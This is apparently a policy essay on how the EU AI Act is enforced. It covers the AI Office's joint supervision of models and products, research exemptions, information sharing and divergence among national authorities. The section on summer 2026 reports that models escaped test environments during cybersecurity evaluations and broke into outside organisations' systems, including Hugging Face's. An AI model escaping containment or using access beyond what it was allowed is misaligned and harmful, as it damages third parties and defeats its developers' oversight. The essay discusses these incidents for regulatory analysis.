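The legislators seem to have disagreed with Austria's reading. Under Recital 85 of the 2024 Act, general-purpose systems may be high-risk systems by themselves or components of them. Article 75(2) of the same text sets out a procedure for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, which would be pointless if Austria were right. Article 3(66) also defines these systems by their capabilities, which are different from intended purposes. If a laboratory sold a general assistant and also advertised it for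 screening applicants, the assistant would be a high-risk system.

Austria's argument is therefore probably wrong in law but close to the truth in practice, because a laboratory can avoid the high-risk class by not mentioning high-risk uses in its documents or by ruling them out. The question has mattered less since the 2026 amendments, because the AI Office will supervise some high-risk products, such as a laboratory's recruitment software, even if Austria is right. But most people do not expect frontier risks to appear in those products.

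### The laboratory incidents of summer 2026

Events in 2026 tested how useful power over products is when a frontier risk materialises. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. OpenAI's later technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally.

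Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also describes an OpenAI incident in May in which models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required for this incident.

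These incidents combined two of the Code's four risks, loss of control and cyber offence, because models escaped their developers' control and entered other organisations' computer systems. They involved no customer, deployer or product on sale, so even an authority with full powers over every chatbot in Europe would have had nothing to inspect.

### What the Commission asked

The Commission began with general questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the August requests for information covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

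On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He also mentioned restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the briefing. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

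The specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had volunteered documents but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and later asked about the total number of incidents.

Only the monitoring question in the August requests comes close to covering how customers use a product, and the Commission could ask it under the model rules. The reported questions would therefore probably have been much the same if national authorities had remained responsible for the laboratories' chatbots.

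The inquiries have not yet become formal cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

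### Does the Act cover a model that is not yet on the market?

A formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemptions for research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models and systems before they go on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

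Together, these provisions seem to put a model that is still being tested beyond the AI Office's reach, and lawyers raised that objection as soon as the inquiries became public. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary in Chinese, calls this a structural gap, because legislators had finished models in mind and the summer's incidents happened before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

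The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Two provisions of the Act support this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and it is hard to see why legislators would mention development if that duty began only afterwards. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, and they may learn this before release.

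However, the lifecycle argument works best for a model that eventually reaches the market. A research model that its developer never releases may go through its whole lifecycle without being sold. There are a few ways around this problem, some more convincing than others.

The internal model may legally be the same model as one already on sale. If OpenAI's research model came from the same large training run as a model it sells, the Commission would treat the two as versions of one model, and could argue that the research model was on the market when the incident happened. The published accounts don't establish whether the two share a training run, so it would be sensible for the AI Office to ask.

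Another argument is that a company can bring a model within the Act by using it internally, if the model is essential to something the company sells or, under Recital 97 of the 2024 Act, if the internal use affects people's rights. Andrš similarly argues that companies can't assume in-house use is out of scope, and points to the growing use of AI in AI research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four routes in Article 2(1) by which the Act could cover internal use, and tests them against the research exemptions. These arguments apply more clearly to an internal agent that writes the company's commercial software than to a one-off safety test, because Article 2(8) exempts testing.

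The weakest argument against applying the exemption is probably that it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The models did end up in the real world, but Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company whose model escaped was not running such a trial.

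The most practical route may be to focus on the company's conduct. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then be that a provider with models on the EU market did not properly assess or contain the risks from developing them. This argument fits Article 55 well for Sol but less well for the research model. On the duty to report incidents, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future ones may not be.

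If the AI Office wins that argument, it still needs an effective remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested holding companies to their commitments under the Code and specifying which measures the regulator could demand, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

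### Where power over products could have helped

The wider product powers do not help resolve the dispute over unreleased models. A model and its test software may together be an AI system, but Article 2(8) exempts both systems and models under development. Article 3(11) treats a company's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service, so an internal agent that a laboratory's staff used in Dublin or Paris might count as a product. But almost no duties would apply unless the staff used it for something like hiring.

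Sol is a more useful case because laboratories build their flagship models into products. After the incident, a supervisor would want to know whether Sol could behave the same way for a paying customer. To find out, the AI Office would have to test the product too, because a product can be safer or more dangerous than its model, and Huxiu notes that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the evaluation.

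A formal product case requires a suspected breach, and no product rule on cyberattack or loss of control applies to a general agent. The AI Office would therefore have to raise these risks as a question about the model, and any order to reduce them would also come under the model rules. Such an order could go further than a product order. If the Commission restricted Sol in the EU, that would affect every product that depends on it, including other firms' products under national supervision.

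Joint supervision might offer more from December 2027. If a laboratory sold a recruitment agent built on a model that had escaped a test environment, the escape would give the AI Office good reason to ask, under the human-oversight duty, whether an employer's staff could notice the agent exceeding its task and stop it in time.

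## Does one body share information better than two that cooperate?

The realistic alternative to joint supervision is two supervisors with a legal duty to share information, not two that never talk to each other. The AI Act still relies on this arrangement for most products that a company builds on someone else's model. If a software firm in Lyon sells a recruitment tool that runs on an AI lab's model, for example, a French authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

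### How a national authority gets information about a model

Suppose the French authority suspects that the Lyon firm's tool ranks applicants unfairly, and wants to know whether the model is the cause. The firm can hand over only what the laboratory gives its customers. In the amended text that the European Commission publishes, Article 75(3) requires the authority to make "all appropriate efforts" to get the rest. If the authority still cannot finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then enforce access to the information and, within 30 days, supply whatever it "considers to be relevant" to whether the tool complies.

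Legislators took this procedure from the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, under which national authorities obtain information from each other. An authority can refuse if the request doesn't show why the information is necessary, or if answering would seriously disrupt its own work. Article 75(3) applies the chapter containing these rules, with the necessary changes, so the AI Office could presumably refuse on the same grounds.

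The route covers only high-risk systems, so the French authority cannot use it before December 2027, and there is no record of how well it works. Three other provisions provide for cooperation, and the European Commission pointed to all four when Member States asked in December 2025 how the two levels would coordinate.

| Provision | When it applies | What the national authority gets | Deadline |
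|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | It cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model | The information that the AI Office considers relevant | 30 days |
| Article 75(2) | It has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose system with a high-risk use breaks the rules | An evaluation together with the AI Office | None |
| Article 74(11) | A category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more Member States | A joint investigation, with coordination support from the AI Office | None |
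| Article 88(2) | It needs help with its tasks, and the help is necessary and proportionate | The Commission's use of its powers over models | None |

Joint investigations under Article 74(11) come closest to joint supervision, because people from national authorities and the Commission work on the same case. Either side can propose an investigation, but the other does not have to agree. The risk must also have already appeared in several countries, so these investigations are of little use to a single authority with an early suspicion.

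An authority investigating a chatbot today, for example over the ban on manipulation, could get help only through Article 88(2). The Commission would have to agree that using its powers was necessary, and it would have no deadline for deciding.

### Delay, completeness and expertise

The 30 days are probably the shortest part of the wait. The French authority first has to try and fail to get the information, which could take months if the companies answer slowly. If the AI Office doesn't hold the information, it has to ask the laboratory. A new evaluation of the model, on which the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, would be unlikely to fit into 30 days.

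A single office avoids the failed attempts and the formal request. It may still have to ask the laboratory for the same documents again before using them in a product case, so some delay remains. I estimate that a single office would save a few months in an ordinary case. That matters if a harmful product is on sale, but less if the danger lies in the model, because the AI Office can act against the model without waiting for a national authority.

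The more serious problem with cooperation is that the information shared may be incomplete. The AI Office decides what is relevant without having investigated the tool, and the French authority cannot ask for a test result that it doesn't know exists. The laboratory's safety report might mention, in a passage about manipulation, that the model changes its tone when it guesses a user's nationality. An official answering a narrow request about CVs could easily miss the connection with unfair rankings, which someone who worked on both files might see.

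National authorities can still find out some things about a model without the file. In slides for Member States in January 2026, the European Commission explained that they may use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial for new products, to test how a model behaves as part of a product, because the model often determines the product's safety, bias and robustness. They may not assess whether the model complies with the model rules. The French authority could run its own test with CVs that are identical except for the names. It would need the AI Office mainly for what such tests don't reveal, such as the training data or the laboratory's internal results.

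Authorities can also share documents more easily than skills. An authority that receives a long technical report may have nobody who can judge whether the tests in it were any good. Member States can call on the scientific panel's experts for help with individual cases. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) suggested a more lasting arrangement, a "competence center" inside an existing regulator where lawyers and computer scientists would work together on specific cases. They expected that the technical staff would be hard to recruit. Under joint supervision, the people who evaluate models already work in the office that investigates the products.

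Joint supervision removes the need for these exchanges only where one company makes both the model and the product, and it requires new ones. From December 2027, a laboratory that sells a high-risk product will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to the authorities of the country where they happened. The AI Office must then inform the authority of the country where the laboratory or its legal representative is situated. If a laboratory with a representative in Ireland sold a recruitment tool that failed in Spain, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not require it to tell the Spanish authority, which supervises the Spanish employers that use the tool. The Spanish authority might still hear from an employer, since employers have their own duty to report.

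### Does the AI Office share information with itself?

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page describes the office as it stood in spring 2026, before it gained wider powers over products. It lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Four of the units work on research, innovation and applications such as health. The other two are "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", and no unit is specifically for products.

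According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*, the Commission planned for the compliance unit to investigate and administer sanctions. The Commission staffed the safety unit mostly with technical specialists, and Stan describes it as the unit that evaluates models. If the units still divide the work this way, a safety evaluator who finds something relevant to a product has to pass it to another unit. The lead scientific adviser, who Mätzler says supports model testing and evaluation, might be a useful link between the units.

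*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission had told Member States that the product mandate would need 53 posts and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, so these 38 are probably the rest. New product supervisors will not know what is in the model files unless someone shows them.

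An office of this size should still find sharing easier than 27 authorities and a Commission department would. Colleagues can ask each other questions without writing a reasoned request, and one director can settle a dispute about who may see a file. But the Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act is a reason for caution. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that Act, so its platform team and the AI Office both have to examine the risks of the same service. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who sees the main remaining gap as institutional and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Her recommendation suggests that belonging to the Commission is not enough to ensure cooperation, although the Commission told Member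 States it was.

The AI Office could reduce the problem by organising its work by company, with a model evaluator, a lawyer and a product investigator assigned to each large laboratory. Without something like this, joint supervision may amount to little more than two units that belong to the same office but work separately.

### Evidence from merged financial supervisors

From the 1980s, many countries replaced separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets with one agency, partly because financial groups had started to combine all three businesses. Supporters expected information to move more easily within one agency than between several.

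*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, a 2006 paper by the International Monetary Fund economists Čihák and Podpiera, compared countries that had merged their financial supervisors with countries that had not. It scored each country on an index from 30 to 120 by how well it met international standards for supervision. In the banking sample of 65 countries, the 12 with a merged supervisor scored about 14 points higher than the rest. The gap fell to about 8 points after adjusting for the general quality of regulation, and to under 5 points, no longer statistically significant, after adjusting for income per person instead. Much of the apparent benefit for banking therefore arose because richer countries had merged their supervisors more often.

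The results were better for insurance and securities. In a sample of 36 countries, merged agencies scored higher on some standards in these sectors, even after the adjustment for income. Their quality also varied less from one sector to another. This was statistically clearest for a group of standards on supervisory practice, which covers cooperation and information sharing but also licensing, inspection and enforcement. That is the closest the study comes to measuring whether merged agencies shared information better. Čihák and Podpiera warn that it cannot establish whether merging improved supervision or whether better supervisors were more likely to merge.

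Merging financial supervisors produced no clear savings in staff. In 14 countries that merged their agencies between 1998 and 2002, supervisory staff grew by 16% from 1996 to 2003, compared with 23% across all 61 countries with data, but the difference was not significant. Savings are more plausible for the AI Office because it would take over the same work from up to 27 member states, whereas each financial merger combined different kinds of work within one country.

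Čihák and Podpiera (2008), in *Integrated financial supervision*, later extended the comparison to 84 countries and again found better supervision of insurance and securities and more consistency across sectors. They also found some support for the "twin peaks" model, in which one agency checks whether firms are financially sound and another checks how they treat customers. For AI, this might mean one supervisor for the large-scale risks of models and another for how products treat people, which resembles the division the EU has just reduced.

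The financial crisis allowed a harder test, because researchers could compare outcomes instead of compliance with standards. Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, studied 102 countries and found that those scoring higher on an index of concentration in financial supervision were less resilient in 2008 and 2009. This is also a correlation, and an economy's resilience depends on much besides the design of its supervisors. But the finding weakens any claim that merging supervisors reliably makes a system safer.

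The British case is ambiguous. The UK had replaced ten supervisors with one, the Financial Services Authority. After the crisis it dissolved the authority and returned bank supervision to the Bank of England, as VoxEU notes. Critics had blamed the merged authority for missing risks at the bank Northern Rock, but they had also blamed poor coordination between the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury, separate bodies that shared responsibility for financial stability.

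Australia's experience is probably more useful to the AI Office in its first years. According to a 2002 review that Čihák and Podpiera cite, Australia's new agency lost experienced staff and industry knowledge because of the merger, and supervision suffered in the short term. They also warn that a merger can leave a "silo" culture in place, or combine agencies only on paper. The AI Office is not absorbing old agencies, so it has no such staff to lose, but it must teach new people a new job while it considers its first cases.

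The finance evidence is a limited guide to AI because financial mergers mostly joined supervisors of different industries, while the AI Office supervises a model and the product built on it when the same company makes both. The closest comparison is the supervision of financial groups, where one part of a group can endanger another. Čihák and Podpiera tested group supervision only indirectly and left it for further research. The evidence gives modest support to the claim that one body applies rules more consistently, but it is of very little use for judging whether a finding about a model will reach the people who investigate the product.

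### Do companies tell less to a supervisor that can punish their products?

The AI Office has to obtain information before it can share it internally. Critics of joint supervision can argue that a laboratory will be less open about its model if the same office can fine it for its chatbot. An engineer might frankly describe a worrying test result to a safety evaluator, but a company lawyer will want it left out if the evaluator's colleagues are investigating the product.

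In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach procedure. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots had reason to worry that the FAA would use the reports against them, so it arranged for NASA to collect them instead. NASA has run the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976.

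Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the contents. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person meets a few other conditions. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. The waiver gives pilots a strong reason to write, though the number of reports doesn't prove that they would have stayed silent if the FAA had collected the reports itself.

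The American aviation system separates voluntary reporting from enforcement, but it is a poor argument against joint supervision, because the FAA supervises both aircraft and the airlines that fly them. Splitting model supervision from product supervision would not separate reporting from enforcement. The AI Office could still fine a laboratory over its model, and Article 75(3) exists to pass information about models to authorities that can impose penalties over products.

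Joint supervision probably discourages candour most on subjects that product rules cover, such as manipulation and non-consensual intimate images. It should do little to discourage candour about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, because product rules place no duties on a general chatbot in those areas that a frank report could help to enforce.

The AI Act mainly relies on compelling companies to provide information. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers. It can also interview company staff during investigations, according to McNeil. But in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents but cannot force it to admit a breach. A company can also answer truthfully but disclose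 only what the Commission asks for.

Complaints and whistleblowers give the AI Office some information that companies would rather not share. Article 87 extends the EU's general whistleblower protections against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections work through Member States' national laws, so they may do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

The early record of compulsory reporting is poor. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a "corporate blog post". OpenAI also failed to file the required report about the RubyGems incident in May. Both incidents happened before August, when the Commission could not yet fine a model provider, so they are better evidence about duties without penalties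 than about how companies behave under threat of a fine. The AI Office's approach before August, which Mätzler describes as very cooperative, did not produce the missing report either.

The EU could keep joint supervision and add a reporting system like NASA's. A university or research institute could collect accounts of near misses from laboratory staff, remove identifying details and publish the lessons. The AI Office would have to promise not to punish a company on the basis of those accounts. The Act provides much less protection, since it only requires authorities setting a fine for a product to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. There are so few frontier laboratories that readers could often guess which one a report came from, so staff would have to rely more on the promise than on anonymity.

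## Would 27 national authorities judge the same product differently?

Supporters of joint supervision also expect it to make decisions more consistent. If each country judged a laboratory's chatbot for itself, the same product could be legal in Vienna and banned in Rome. Such a difference could mean that one authority made a mistake, but the law may also leave room for both answers.

### How many authorities are there?

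In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counts about 2,000 national bodies that may apply the Act to products, plus 208 that protect fundamental rights. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and the regional inspectorate for economic activities in Madeira. The number is high because the Act also covers AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, and each of those laws has its own inspectors.

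CMS's figure probably overstates the problem. Its product categories include tobacco and crystal glass, which do not appear in Annex I, and a recycling agency is unlikely to examine a chatbot. A chatbot or recruitment tool would normally face one main authority per country, so 27 is more realistic. Even 27 is too high for now, because many countries have been slow to designate theirs.

CMS writes that the Member States met the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, but other sources contradict this. *Portugal is not alone*, a Portuguese news report by ECO, found that only seven countries had appointed an AI regulator shortly after the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list had eight contact points, some of them still provisional. A copy from spring 2026, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, marks the choices of Luxembourg,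 Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption, which leaves five that are not provisional.

The Future of Life Institute uses a stricter measure, whether a country has named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both. Twelve had named only one, or had a bill or an announcement, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither. Germany's law then came into force on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Poland's bill passed the lower house in June.

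Denmark shows how uncertain these counts are. The institute lists it among the nine, under a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report of 6 August, says the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and people had nowhere to complain. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's rules, which would explain the contradiction. A fair estimate for December 2026 is that about ten countries, perhaps a few more, have completed the process.

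The countries that have named their authorities have picked very different bodies. Italy's main authority is its cybersecurity agency, Hungary's is the minister for enterprise development, and Luxembourg plans to use its data protection commission. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. A cybersecurity agency and a data protection commission may well notice different faults in the same product.

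The authorities' independence from government may matter too. Novelli and colleagues cite research on EU administration suggesting that national agencies at arm's length from ministries tend to build direct links with their EU counterparts, which leads to more uniform practice. By that reasoning, Hungary's minister is more likely to diverge from the other authorities than Germany's network regulator is.

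National authorities have been able to enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules since 2 August 2026, but a country without an authority can't judge products at all. Marcelin reports that researchers warn of uneven enforcement. For now, that unevenness is therefore mostly between countries that can act and countries that can't. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half of them apply the AI Act. It concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than differing national rules do.

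### ChatGPT in 2023

No two national authorities have yet published conflicting decisions about the same product under the AI Act. The best evidence comes from data protection law, which national authorities have already applied to two chatbots.

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, told people too little about it, did not check users' ages and let ChatGPT give false information about real people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information, adding an age check and letting people across Europe object to the use of their data for training.

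No other EU authority issued such an order. Spain's authority opened a preliminary investigation in April, and France's was looking into complaints. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, warned against rushing into bans that might not hold up. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force.

The GDPR normally prevents this kind of divergence with a "one-stop shop", under which the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base leads the case. OpenAI had no EU base in early 2023, so each authority could act in its own territory. After OpenAI set up in Ireland in 2024, the Irish authority became its lead supervisor.

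Neither side's choice was clearly an error. The GDPR lets authorities choose among warnings, orders, bans and fines, and they differed mainly over how urgent the case was and how much they needed to know before acting. The task force published only preliminary views in May 2024 because national investigations were still under way. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million that December, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

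Divergence had both a cost and a benefit in this case. Italians lost the service for four weeks, but people in the other 26 countries gained a way to object to training because one authority had acted alone.

### DeepSeek in 2025

When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the Garante asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Ireland's authority also sent questions and France's said it would, but neither restricted the service.

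Berlin's data protection commissioner instead asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop sending German users' data to China, bring the transfers into line with the GDPR or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide for themselves whether to remove it.

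Italy's and Berlin's actions against DeepSeek were compatible, since the company could have broken both sets of rules. The Garante's order was mainly about missing information and the lack of a legal basis, while Berlin's complaint was about transfers to China. Authorities elsewhere that took no action had not found the app lawful. They may have had other priorities or too few staff, or have been waiting for another authority to finish. Outsiders cannot distinguish a considered decision not to act from neglect, so it is difficult to say how much of the divergence was lawful choice.

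The Digital Omnibus on AI would not have prevented either episode. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence only under the AI Act, and data protection authorities keep their powers over the same chatbots. If Italy's authority under the AI Act wanted to stop ChatGPT today, it would have to ask the AI Office to act. The Garante could still issue an order like the one it issued in 2023 if it had grounds, but the one-stop shop would now limit it to urgent temporary measures in most cases.

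### The tools against divergence

The strongest tool is the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81 of the Act. If the Italian authority, for example, orders a firm from Lyon to withdraw a chatbot that runs on another company's model, it must notify the Commission and the other Member States. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the order counts as justified and the other countries must take similar measures. If the Commission or another authority objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. Depending on the decision, the other countries must take similar measures or Italy must withdraw its order.

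CMS hopes this will solve most harmonisation problems. It should work well when one authority acts and others disagree, which is roughly what happened with ChatGPT. It doesn't help when an authority fails to act, for example by never opening a case, because there is then no measure to notify. It covers restrictions on a product, such as a withdrawal, but not fines, so two countries could fine the same firm very different amounts for the same breach.

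The European AI Board works by persuasion and has no power to resolve a disagreement, unlike the European Data Protection Board, which can settle certain disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. One of the AI Board's subgroups brings the market surveillance authorities together. Uuk reports that Member States compared their experience with market surveillance and the prohibitions at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. The AI Board also adopted rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, which may give it more continuity.

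The Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions and on the definition of an AI system give all authorities its interpretation of the Act, which reduces disagreement about what the words mean. They are less useful when two authorities agree on the meaning but only one considers a harm "significant", or when one ran better tests.

The German AI Association, which speaks for many start-ups and smaller firms, asked in March 2026 for a stronger rule that would require national authorities to consult the AI Office when they read the same provision differently. The Office would give a binding or advisory opinion by a set deadline. A binding opinion would close much of the gap that the safeguard procedure leaves, because it would not depend on one authority first restricting a product. But it would not help with authorities that never look at the product.

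### What happened when two supervisors rated the same banks

It is usually hard to tell whether two authorities judge differently or simply see different companies. American bank supervision allows an unusually clean test because a rule makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) uses this rule to compare them.

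A state-chartered US bank is supervised by its state and by either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, the state and federal supervisors take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months. Both rate it on the same scale, CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year, and neither supervisor systematically examines banks in worse condition than the other does. State-chartered banks made up about 80% of US commercial banks by number and 38% by assets.

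Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating and was largest for management, the part that depends most on the examiner's judgement. The true gap may be larger, because some banks tidied up their accounts before a federal visit.

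The more lenient supervisors seem to have been wrong at least some of the time. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and their failed banks cost more to wind up. Banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later. The economists rejected the idea that the split was a sensible arrangement in which a gentle supervisor wins a bank's confidence and a strict one follows up. They did so partly because state supervisors were actively undoing federal downgrades, and partly because state supervisors became even more lenient when the local economy was weak, which was when strictness mattered most.

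Concern for the local economy was one of the main reasons for the leniency, and local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor. State supervisors also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The economists found no support for corruption, including the prospect of jobs in the industry, as an explanation.

State supervisors objected to the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they disputed some of the data and complained of bias, because two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. That is a fair reason for caution, but the law sets the rotation, and the researchers' employer could not influence which supervisor examined a bank in a given year. The economists also slightly softened their claim about the consequences, from stating in the 2013 manuscript that inconsistency makes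 regulation less effective to saying in the published abstract that it may.

The most important result for Europe is probably that supervisors differed widely despite having the same rules, the same rating scale and decades of practice. The AI Act has vaguer terms and no rating scale, and there is almost no practice in applying it, so the 27 authorities will very likely differ too. Both causes of the differences also exist in Europe, where some countries will have far fewer AI specialists than others and some will be reluctant to punish a promising local company.

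Reluctance to act against domestic firms should matter less for AI products than it did for banks. A state supervisor was one of only two bodies that examined a given bank, whereas any national authority can act against an AI product sold in its country. If French officials were lenient with a firm from Lyon, German officials could still act against its products sold in Germany. The shortage of specialists is a more serious problem and a stronger reason for a central office.

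### One model, two supervisors

Joint supervision removes one inconsistency but creates another. When a laboratory and a rival offer chatbots built on the same model, the AI Office judges the laboratory's and national authorities judge the rival's, even though the two can compete for the same customers.

The ban on non-consensual intimate images shows how regulators could treat the two companies differently. Suppose both companies' apps produce such an image once in every thousand attempts by a determined user. The AI Office might decide that the laboratory's safeguards are reasonable by current standards, while a national authority might decide that the rival's are not, perhaps because it has just dealt with a group of victims. The rival would then have to withdraw its app while the laboratory's stayed on sale.

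The AI Office could equally be the stricter supervisor, because it can evaluate the laboratory's model if it has grounds and so may know about weaknesses that a national authority would never find. In a country that has not yet named an authority, nobody enforces the Act against the rival. The laboratory probably has the more active supervisor at the moment, since the AI Office has staff and is already corresponding with the big developers, while several countries have barely started.

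A laboratory that builds a product on its own model has one supervisor under the Act for that product, while a rival that rents a model and sells across the EU may have to answer questions from up to 27. Having a single supervisor therefore mainly helps companies that can afford to train their own models, not the smaller firms that rent them.

Industry bodies have still welcomed the stronger AI Office. The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 members, says in its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) that a central enforcement authority can make an important contribution to coherent supervision, and it warns against overlapping powers. In the same passage, eco demands that authorities judge comparable AI systems by uniform standards throughout the EU, so that differing interpretations don't distort competition. The same-provider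 rule does not guarantee this, because the authority that judges a product depends on who trained its model, so comparable products can fall under different authorities.

Two provisions reduce this problem. If a national authority restricts the rival's app, the safeguard procedure lets the Commission object, and the Commission would presumably compare the case with its own decision on the laboratory. The AI Office must also publish its decisions when it finds a breach, so national authorities can follow its reasoning. But the Act seems to lack an equivalent of the EU competition law rule that bars national authorities from contradicting a Commission decision on the same conduct. And a decision to leave the laboratory alone may never be made public, in which case the rival's supervisor would have nothing to follow.

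The AI Office could do more without a change in the law. It could publish the tests it uses on laboratories' products, and their pass thresholds, so that national authorities could run the same tests on competing products. Companies might also prepare for the published tests, so the office would have to keep some questions secret and share them only with other supervisors.

Differences between national authorities matter less for frontier risks than they seem to. The product rules for a general chatbot cover only one of the Code's four risks, harmful manipulation, so two supervisors could not reach conflicting product decisions on the other three. Consistency could matter a good deal for manipulation, since a manipulative technique that one supervisor stops in the laboratory's chatbot might persist in a dozen other chatbots built on the same model.

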